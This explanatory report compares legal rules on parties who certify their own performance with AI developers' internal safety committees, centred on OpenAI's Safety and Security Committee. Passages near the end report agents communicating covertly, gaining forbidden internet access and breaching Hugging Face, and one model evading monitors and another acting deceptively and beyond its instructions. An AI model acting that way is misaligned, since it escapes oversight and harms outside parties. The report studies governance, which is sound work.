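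St James argued that the duty was enough protection. Jackson accepted that a company could in principle decide against its own interest, but thought this would be harder for an organisation than for a senior professional within it. He distinguished between being independent and acting independently. An employee is not independent of the employer, but can still use professional skill to find the right answer rather than the one that suits the employer.

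Jackson drew this distinction from earlier cases, including one from the 1940s about ship repairs. The surveyor who had to approve the repairs was also the president and a director of the company that owned the ship. The courts let him fill the role but expected him to judge independently. When he withheld his certificate to obtain paperwork he did not need, they let the repairers claim payment without the certificate.

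St James also pointed out that an architect had to sign most of the certificates and a cost consultant had to sign the payment certificates. Jackson found this insufficient because neither could compel St James to issue a certificate. Outside testers who advise a developer's safety committee are in a similar position if the committee can ignore them.

Ashdown would have the same problem as St James if its contract named an outside expert and it later replaced the expert with its own directors. If the contract named the committee from the start, the cloud company could rely much less on *Scheldebouw*. In the earlier cases where the certifier was the employer's employee, Jackson found that the contractor had generally known this from the outset and signed "with his eyes open". Ashdown would also be in a stronger position if the clause let a committee of named directors decide without further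 approval, rather than letting "Ashdown" decide.

### When the other side agreed to it

In 2010 a mudslide hit three neighbouring properties in San Juan Capistrano, California. The owners sued one another and settled in 2013. Each agreed to repair their own land according to a plan and to obtain a written report from an engineer or geologist stating that the work substantially complied with it. In 2017 two of the owners sued the third, a couple named the Mahonys. According to LCW's *When A Contract Designates A Third Person To Certify Performance* (2021), the two owners alleged that the Mahonys' repairs were "dramatically and substantively different" from what the settlement required. The Mahonys' own engineer had reported that the work complied.

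The Mahonys won at trial and again in the California Court of Appeal in 2021. The courts treated the engineer's report as conclusive unless there was bad faith, fraud or gross negligence, and the trial court found no evidence of any of them, according to Justia's *Coral Farms, L.P. v. Mahony*. The losing side argued that neighbours who distrusted each other and had negotiated the repairs in detail would not have let each owner's engineer approve something different. The appeal court replied that they should perhaps have negotiated a different contract, as quoted in National Law Review's *When One Party's Professional Decides The Sufficiency Of That Party's Performance* (2021).

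The settlement did not call the reports final. According to Midpage (2021), a legal research service, the court held that the law implied finality because California courts have long treated the decision of a person chosen under a contract as final.

English judges want more explicit wording. Jackson quotes Lord Hoffmann, who said in a House of Lords case that an architect "can hardly be called independent" of the employer, and that a contract needs very clear words to make the architect's decisions conclusive. Where the words are clear, English courts enforce them. In *Balfour Beatty v Docklands Light Railway* (1996), the contract expressly made the employer the certifier, and the Court of Appeal enforced it despite evident misgivings.

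The California arrangement was at least even-handed, because each owner had an engineer and so had the same chance to get away with poor work. Ashdown's cloud partner has no such power over Ashdown. But the partner signed a contract that used the word "conclusive", so a California court would probably hold it to a clearance that the committee gave honestly.

### When a conflict earns less deference

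Wanda Glenn, an employee of the American retailer Sears, had a serious heart condition. The insurer MetLife both decided and paid claims under Sears's disability plan, so it saved money whenever it refused one. MetLife paid Glenn for two years and sent her to a law firm that helped her claim federal disability benefits. An administrative judge found that her illness ruled out essentially any job. MetLife received three-quarters of her backdated federal benefits, and the lawyers took the rest. MetLife then decided that she could do a desk job and stopped paying her.

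In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that MetLife had a conflict of interest because it both decided claims under a benefit plan and paid them. The plan gave MetLife discretion over claims, so a court could overturn its decision only if it had abused that discretion. Courts should still defer to a decider with a conflict, but they should weigh the conflict as one factor in judging whether it abused its discretion. The conflict can decide the case if the other factors are closely balanced.

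Justice Breyer wrote for the majority that an insurer's conflict of interest could matter a great deal if the insurer had a history of biased decisions, but hardly at all if it kept the people who decide claims apart from those concerned with its finances, or penalised inaccurate decisions whichever side they favoured.

MetLife lost. It had profited from the argument that Glenn could not work and then ignored the federal finding that she could not. It had also emphasised one favourable medical report over more detailed unfavourable ones, and had not given its own experts all the evidence. Justice Kennedy agreed with the majority's approach but wanted to send the case back so that MetLife could show what it had done to keep its decisions accurate.

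Other justices thought the conflict should matter less. Chief Justice Roberts agreed that MetLife should lose, but he would have considered the conflict only if there was evidence that it had affected the decision. Justice Scalia argued that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on who makes it. Under the majority's approach, he said, a trustee with a conflict would have to avoid a reasonable option that looked self-serving, even though a trustee without a conflict could choose it. That may be unfair to the trustee in a dispute over money. For Ashdown's committee, it would mean holding a model back in a close case, which is easier to defend when a wrong clearance could kill people.

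*Glenn* interprets a federal law on employee benefits and would not govern Ashdown's contract. It is still the most useful of these cases for designing a committee, because it identifies things a company can change. A court that followed it would defer more to Ashdown's directors if they held no shares in the company, stayed out of decisions about revenue, and were accountable for wrongly blocking a model as well as wrongly clearing one. It would defer less if Ashdown had withheld the worst test results from them. Ashdown would also want to record its precautions before any dispute arose, since MetLife never got the chance to produce such records.

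### Binding for now, open to argument later

In *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings Ltd v Blacks Outdoor Retail Ltd* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, the leases let a landlord certify how much its tenant, the retailer Blacks, owed each year in service charges. The certificate was "conclusive" unless there was manifest or mathematical error or fraud. Blacks refused to pay £407,842.77 in charges for two years, saying they were excessive and included items the leases did not cover.

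The landlord claimed that its certificate settled what Blacks owed, an interpretation the court called "pay now, argue never". Blacks said that the certificate settled only what the landlord had spent, so it could dispute its own share before paying. The judges, by four to one, chose an interpretation that neither side had proposed, "pay now, argue later". Blacks had to pay the certified sum at once, but could then sue to recover anything it did not owe.

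Lord Hamblen, for the majority, thought it would be surprising if a tenant had let the landlord decide arguable questions of liability "as judge in his own cause", without hearing the tenant's side. The leases also gave Blacks up to a year to inspect the landlord's receipts and invoices, which would have been largely pointless if Blacks could do nothing about an overcharge it found. Courts presume that people do not give up their legal remedies unless the contract clearly says so.

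Lord Briggs dissented because he found nothing in the leases to support the compromise. Rowan (2023), in *An Inconclusive Account*, agrees, arguing that "conclusive" as to "the sum payable" should have its ordinary meaning. On the wording alone, Rowan and Lord Briggs have the better argument. Mishcon de Reya (2023), in *Can a landlord mark its own homework?*, thinks the decision may affect every contract in which one party can certify facts or law conclusively. Its effect may be narrower, since the majority relied partly on the inspection rights and other terms of these leases.

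A court that applied this approach to Ashdown would have to consider whether anyone could undo the result. Blacks could get its money back, but nobody can recall a model that users have already copied. If the committee cleared a model and the cloud company had to launch now and argue later, the model might do harm before the argument was heard. If the committee blocked the model, Ashdown could wait and argue later, though it would lose sales. Treating a decision as provisional is therefore much safer when the decision stops a launch than when it permits one.

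### Telling the other side about the conflict

Consent means little if the other side does not know about the conflict. In *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968), a painting subcontractor went to arbitration over payment for its work. The supposedly neutral member of the three-person panel was an engineering consultant whom the main contractor had paid about $12,000 over four or five years, partly for work on the projects in dispute. The subcontractor learned of this only after losing. The US Supreme Court set the award aside, although nobody had accused the arbitrator of actual bias.

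The UK Supreme Court's *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020) had a different outcome. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, Halliburton claimed on its insurance with Chubb, and the dispute went to arbitration. The companies could not agree on a chairman, so the High Court appointed Chubb's candidate, Mr Rokison. He later accepted two more appointments in disputes arising from the same disaster, one from Chubb, without telling Halliburton.

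The judges held that arbitrators have a legal duty to disclose anything that might reasonably raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and that Rokison had breached it. But they refused to remove him, because they found that a fair-minded and informed observer would not see a real possibility of bias. The law on disclosure had been unclear at the time, he had received no secret payment, and he had offered to consider resigning from the later cases if they came to overlap with Halliburton's.

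Ashdown's cloud partner already knows that the committee consists of Ashdown's directors. A duty to disclose would matter more for facts the partner could not see, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date. Lady Arden, one of the judges in *Halliburton*, observed that even when a conflict is disclosed, the parties can waive it only if it would not prevent the arbitrator from acting impartially.

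### How Delaware courts test a board committee

Company law has dealt more directly with committees of directors. In *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), a shareholder sued officers and directors of an American company on the company's behalf. Four years later the board appointed two new outside directors and made them a committee to decide whether the lawsuit should continue. The board's resolution made the committee's decision final and binding on the company. The committee decided the company should have the case dismissed.

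The Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge could review that decision. The company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds after a proper investigation. Even then, the judge may apply their own business judgment and let the lawsuit continue. The court worried that directors judging fellow directors might sympathise with them, since they could one day be in the same position.

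Under *Zapata*, the company has to prove the committee's independence, whereas a party that challenges an ordinary expert has to prove bias. OpenAI might find independence hard to prove because its nonprofit and for-profit boards overlap heavily. However, the test applies to committees that try to end certain shareholder lawsuits. A decision to release a product is normally a business decision, which Delaware judges leave alone if the directors were informed, had no personal interest and acted in good faith. *Zapata* would apply to Ashdown if shareholders sued its directors over a harmful release and the board set up a committee to stop the case. The cloud company could apply the same test to the release itself by writing it into the contract.

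### Rulings for and against the developer

In most of these disputes, the decision helped the decider's own side. MetLife kept the benefits, the landlord sent a larger bill, and the Mahonys avoided redoing their repairs. Judges had reason to doubt these decisions because self-interest, rather than the evidence, could explain them. If Ashdown's committee blocks a launch two weeks before the date and the company loses the sales, self-interest doesn't explain the ruling. The directors' loyalty to Ashdown then makes the ruling easier to believe, and a court would have little reason to examine it more closely than an outside expert's.

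Who will challenge a ruling also depends on whether it blocks or clears the launch. If the committee blocks it, Ashdown's executives have a reason to complain, and they can ask the full board to overrule the committee if the board has kept that power. If the committee clears it, nobody at Ashdown has a reason to object. Jackson made a similar point about St James, which would never have challenged its own certificates. The cloud company could object, but it also earns money from the launch, and the people whom the model might harm have no rights under the contract.

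A strict ruling can still be self-serving. Suppose Ashdown had promised to launch with the cloud company by a fixed date, and a rival cloud company then offered better terms. A finding that the safeguards were inadequate would give Ashdown an excuse to miss the date. The committee's conflict would count against a ruling that blocked the model, so a court would need to know which outcome Ashdown wanted when the committee decided.

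## What can developers' own safety boards order, and have they done it?

OpenAI has a real counterpart to Ashdown's invented committee. Its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, can stop the release of a model. The legal basis for the committee's powers is unusually public because OpenAI agreed to them with two state attorneys general. Much less is known about how the committee has used them. Its chair has testified that it formally requested two delays, but OpenAI has not said when or why.

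### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI's safety committee started as an advisory body. In May 2024, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that he would lead it, which meant he would help advise the company he ran. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

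The new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024) reported that Altman left the committee, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest.

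The committee's powers became a public matter when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI first proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, examined the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity.

Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments, several of which concern the committee.

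### What the committee can order

The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or even halt its release. It can do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The committee therefore has much more freedom than Ashdown's umpire. OpenAI's executives could not overturn a halt by showing that the model had passed every test in the *Preparedness Framework*. They would also find it hard to argue, as the buyers did in *Veba*, that the decider had departed from its instructions, because the published agreements prescribe no test for the committee.

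The executives might still argue that the committee's objection had nothing to do with safety or security. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of those words, but Kolter interprets them broadly. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), he said the committee was concerned not only with existential risks but with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article's examples ranged from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

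Under the approval right promised in the California Attorney General's memorandum, a launch that needs approval must wait until the committee finishes its review and approves it. If the committee only had the power to halt launches, the model would go out unless members noticed a problem and acted in time. Neither the contract that grants the approval right nor the board's 2024 resolution is public, so outsiders cannot tell which launches need approval.

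The published terms are also vague about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee oversees safety practices during development as well as deployment, but halting a release is the only drastic measure listed in the agreements. The committee could reasonably interpret its power to require "mitigation measures" as including the power to stop a training run or a test. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the parties would have written such a disruptive power into the agreements if they had intended it.

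On safety and security issues, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore can't argue that a delay would cost too much money, but can still argue that it would let a less careful competitor take the lead. That argument could be a sincere concern about safety or a more respectable way to express the concern about money.

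### Who could overrule a halt?

If the promised contract is in place, neither OpenAI's executives nor the for-profit's board should be able to release a model that the committee has stopped. But the nonprofit's board, which created the committee, can change the committee's authority. It must give the California Attorney General advance notice of a material change but doesn't need consent. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change, although it requires at least 21 days for some others, such as moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California.

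The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the for-profit's directors, so it could dismiss directors who ignored a halt. But almost everyone on the nonprofit's board is also a director of the for-profit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) adds that the for-profit's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group worries that shareholders could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission.

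The attorneys general are an outside check. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee cleared a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because committee members have legal duties to the nonprofit's mission. This would partly solve a problem in the Ashdown example, where nobody inside the company had a reason to challenge a decision to clear a model. However, an attorney general would need evidence of the members' reasons, so the group wants the committee to document each important decision at the time.

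A stock market listing may complicate these arrangements. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee will keep its contractual rights after the listing.

### The two requested delays

In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed a model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

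Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than advise. It is also some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the for-profit. In October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever done this.

It is still weak evidence of how the committee would fare in a serious dispute. The committee asked for delays rather than ordering them, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or over what concerns. The executives may have complied without objection because they accepted the committee's authority, or because it asked for a few more days on models that were not ready anyway. Kolter also had an interest in presenting the committee as effective, since the trial was partly about whether the nonprofit still mattered.

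Informal delays may matter more in practice. If a launch has to wait for the committee's final review, members can delay it by asking another question, without declaring the model unsafe or confronting the executives. This is useful if the data are incomplete, but it leaves outsiders little to examine because the committee may never have to make a formal decision.

### How independent is the committee?

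OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent, and the position of its chair, Kolter, partly supports this. The chair may not sit on the for-profit's board, but can observe all meetings of that board and its committees. The chair also receives the information the directors regularly get, and anything else they are given about safety and security. This arrangement only works if managers keep the directors well informed, because the chair will not learn from the board's papers about a problem that managers have not reported to the board.

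The other members may sit on both boards. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, the members OpenAI named alongside Kolter in 2024, all did so in September 2026. As directors of the for-profit, they help to oversee a business that depends on releasing new models, while also serving on a committee that might have to stop a release.

Directors with both roles must take annual training, provided by the for-profit's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on how the two roles' duties differ. In 2025, Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the roles separate.

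Not For Private Gain identified commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman and the chairman, Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Of the four committee members named in 2024, only D'Angelo is among the six. His company's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer.

On that evidence, the committee has fewer commercial ties than the board as a whole. Customers may also want new models quickly but could suffer if they are unreliable, so it is unclear whether their interests favor faster release or more caution.

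Even a director who served only the nonprofit would have a conflict of interest, because the nonprofit owns a large stake in the business. That stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion, at the time of the restructuring. The nonprofit also holds a warrant under which it will receive more shares if the for-profit's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the committee favour speed over caution. The directors would not receive money from the warrant themselves, so they would be less tempted than a shareholder. But a director who believes in the charity's work may readily accept that a larger endowment justifies some risk.

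### Part-time directors without known staff

The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to this oversight. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, and it still had no chief executive.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the for-profit must provide the staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A court might question letting one side decide, but the provision gives the nonprofit a strong formal position. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely explanations are that the nonprofit has not asked for them or that the overlapping boards have not treated the matter as urgent.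 OpenAI may also have provided help without announcing it.

Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* added to the critics' concern. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the for-profit does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer does not show that the committee is inactive. Still, it is strange to describe the nonprofit that way when it can stop the for-profit's launches.

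OpenAI has said little publicly to answer such concerns. LAist reported that the company did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

OpenAI had committed to having a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board and to publishing its first annual report on progress towards its mission, both by late October 2026 or soon afterwards. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had done neither by early September, though neither was overdue. Two directors who had joined in July served on both boards.

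The second director would help the committee only by joining it or supporting it on the nonprofit's board, and the agreements require neither. The annual report could be more informative if it described the requested delays. The memorandum requires a report on progress towards the mission but does not specifically require an account of the committee's decisions.

### What did the committee know before the Hugging Face attack?

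A committee can rule only on problems that someone brings to it. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs in the weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company has not said whether anyone told the committee about them.

The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. OpenAI meant to keep many of them isolated from the internet and from one another. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

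On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Over the following week, agents broke into Hugging Face.

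OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company responded poorly to early warnings and failed to escalate them properly. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so the committee probably did not either, although someone could have told its members about the earlier sightings.

The committee had a clearer role after the attack. OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and would review the completed investigation with it. In its later technical report, OpenAI said the investigation and repairs had gone through its established safety governance, which includes the committee. OpenAI mentioned no order from the committee in either account.

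Telling the committee on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a power to halt releases would not have covered it. The committee would have had to rely on its less clearly defined power to require mitigation measures. Its part-time members would also have had to understand the warning and agree on a response within about two weeks.

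Staff can act faster than a safety board. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also plans to clarify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

The committee could have been more useful before the tests began. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A committee that meets only occasionally could have required such monitoring for every dangerous test and let staff decide whether to stop a particular one.

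In August OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. The company presented these pauses as its own decisions. A voluntary pause can be as strict as one the committee orders, but managers can end it without asking anyone else.

### Who decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra?

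On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger safeguards and better behaviour than in the previous model, but also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. Someone had to decide whether the improvements outweighed this weakness, but the overview does not mention the committee or identify who approved the release.

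Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

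It is not publicly known who made this decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI as a whole. Management normally makes such decisions under the *Preparedness Framework*, and Jain's role in explaining this one suggests that management made it. But she might also have explained a committee decision, or managers might have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to block it. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can refuse a release, but not that its committee has refused one.

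The committee's wide discretion could be useful because the reported faults concern the model's behaviour, while the framework's thresholds mainly measure dangerous capabilities. A model that misleads its users could be less safe to release than one already on sale, even if it is no more capable. The agreements with the attorneys general allow the committee to stop such a model without finding that it has crossed a threshold.

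The decision hurt OpenAI. The journalist Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it became public the day before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Self-interest does not explain the decision, nor does it explain a blocked launch at Ashdown.

Jackson nevertheless argues that no private company should make such decisions, because competition gives each one a reason to release its best model and a competitor may be less careful. He is right that one good decision does not guarantee the next. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults. If management made the decision alone, it can also decide by itself when the faults are fixed. A halt by the committee would offer more protection, provided OpenAI needed the committee's agreement to lift it.

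### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, has power over the company's board but does not approve individual models. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The trustees could therefore influence a decision about a model only through the directors they appoint. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

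Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave decisions about individual models to management. Under the 2025 versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company could deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards. They had to inform the board and the trust, but did not need the trust's approval. The board could presumably overrule them, since it supervises the chief executive.

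The 2025 versions of the policy also required Anthropic to ask outside experts to comment on its assessments, and to commission a regular outside review of whether it had followed its procedures. A 2026 rewrite added outside review of the company's risk reports in some circumstances. Like METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, these reviews cannot block a release.

ITPro reports that Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos to the public and offered it only to approved organisations. ITPro describes this as the company's decision and does not mention the trust.

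Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework named two internal councils, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council, among the bodies that could review a model with dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, Google would generally release such a model only after one of its governance bodies had found the case for the model's safety adequate, so a council's finding could decide the matter within the company. But Google's own leaders and staff run the councils, and its senior management could change the councils' powers or membership. Neither council is publicly known to have refused a release.

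These arrangements give OpenAI's committee the strongest public claim to independent authority over a particular launch. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's finances, but their power is less direct. Google DeepMind's councils can review a model before release, but they are part of the organisation that wants to release it.

### The Microsoft board that had to approve releases

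Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, that had to approve the release of their most capable models. In principle, each company could use the board to restrain the other, which a committee of one company's directors cannot do. But both companies had an interest in launching products, and together they could change the arrangement.

Microsoft bypassed the board at least once, by testing an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without prior approval. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after initially denying it. The board could withhold its approval, but it could not prevent Microsoft from running the test without asking. There is no public record that the board ever refused a release.

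## What happened when companies agreed to be bound by outsiders?

OpenAI's safety committee and the board it once shared with Microsoft both drew their members from the companies whose launches they reviewed. Some companies have gone further and agreed to accept outsiders' decisions. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that independent experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that does most work better than people do. They dropped this agreement after six months. Meta agreed to let a board of outside experts overrule it on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. That board is still operating after more than six years.

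### What a declaration of AGI would have changed

In return for its first investment in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft gained commercial rights to the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, but not to AGI itself. The companies' 36-page contract later became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

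OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). VentureBeat listed Altman and two other OpenAI executives among the board's six members in November 2023. If the board declared AGI, the new system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and the companies' other commercial terms. Anthony Casey, a law professor, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for directors to decide such an operational question, but he saw no legal obstacle.

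Microsoft had therefore knowingly accepted a decision-maker from the other side, like the contractors in the cases that Mr Justice Jackson reviewed in *Scheldebouw*. A court would probably have enforced a declaration the directors made honestly. The definition left them plenty of room for judgment, because honest people can disagree about how much of the world's work counts as "most" and how to measure whether a system outperforms humans at it.

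OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a more measurable test for AGI in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a news report based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying the test still required a forecast, because it depended on what the systems could earn rather than on profits already earned. The test also measured something different from the 2019 definition, since a system might earn large profits without outperforming people at most jobs.

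OpenAI could benefit from this power without using it. Fortune (2025) described it as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The technology writer Siegler called the board's role "a huge conflict of interest", even though the board was supposed to consult Microsoft.

### An expert panel to check the declaration

In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI would still make any declaration of AGI, but an independent expert panel would then verify it (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would also lose less from a declaration than before, because its licence would now last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Several other terms still depended on AGI, and the table compares them with the terms the companies announced in April 2026.

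| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud services that could offer OpenAI's models to software developers | Mainly Microsoft's Azure, until AGI | Any provider |
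| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The payments were reportedly about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft against that.

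The published terms did not let Microsoft or the panel raise the question. This made sense in a commercial contract, because the company that could ask for a verdict also had a motive to ask. But in a safety review, a developer that suspects its model is dangerous may prefer not to ask, and a panel that had to wait for the developer's request might never rule.

Neither company published the names of the panel's members, the standard they would apply, or who would choose and pay them. Transformer noted at the time that both the procedure and the definition were unclear. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. If that definition still included the profit test, a panel of AI researchers would have been judging a financial question that accountants are better qualified to answer.

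The companies also never said whether the panel's verdict would be final. If the panel had rejected a declaration of AGI and its decision was final except for manifest error, as in the London Stadium contract, OpenAI would have had little chance of overturning it, because whether a system outperforms people at most work is nearly always arguable. But if nothing in the contract prevented a second attempt, OpenAI could have declared AGI again a month later. The private contract may have dealt with both issues.

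### How the companies dropped the clause

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did the technology journalist Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The announcement did not mention the panel. The panel may still exist on paper to decide when Microsoft's rights to research methods end, but its verdict would no longer affect the payments. There is no public record of OpenAI making a formal declaration or of the panel ruling on one.

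Both companies got something in return. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* judged that access to more computing power was worth more to the company than the AGI clause. Microsoft got payments that an AGI declaration could not end early, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The amendment was at least the third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

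Parties that create an outside panel by contract can also agree to abolish it. While the October agreement was in force, either company could have insisted on the panel, because neither could amend the agreement alone. Once both wanted different terms, nobody else had a published right to object. The public was not a party to the contract, although OpenAI had once said, as VentureBeat reported, that Microsoft agreed to leave AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

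A safety umpire would face the same risk. Ashdown and its cloud partner both earn money from a launch, so if the umpire blocked it, the two companies could agree to replace the umpire or relax the standard. To prevent this, the contract would have to give someone with different interests a say over amendments.

### Why Meta let outsiders overrule it

Meta's Oversight Board came out of a crisis. By 2018 the company, then called Facebook, faced a scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of its users' data, and critics blamed the company for contributing to atrocities against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. That year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced plans for an independent body to review some of its content decisions.

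The board decides whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up by checking the decision against Meta's published rules and then against international human rights law. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the board, compares the company's rules to statutes and the board's work to judicial review. Even if Meta applied a rule correctly, the board can find that the rule itself violates human rights.

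Under the board's charter, users can ask for a review once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board chooses which cases to hear. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation from inside the company, roughly estimates that it takes perhaps one in 100,000 or fewer. Critics often complain about this, but Klonick thinks they are mistaken, because many disputed decisions are simple errors that Meta is willing to reverse. The board can concentrate on cases that raise a wider problem.

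### Which of the board's decisions bind Meta?

The board's ruling that a particular post must stay up or come down binds Meta, unless carrying it out could break the law. The hardest test of this power that Yoshino describes involved Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech posted on Facebook. Meta left the video up, and Yoshino concedes that its reasons were arguable. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take the video down, and Meta complied, although board members feared that Hun Sen would respond by banning Facebook or shutting down the country's internet.

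The board also recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta declined. It must respond publicly to the board's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. The board therefore could not stop Hun Sen from posting again, even though it could order Meta to remove a speech he had already posted.

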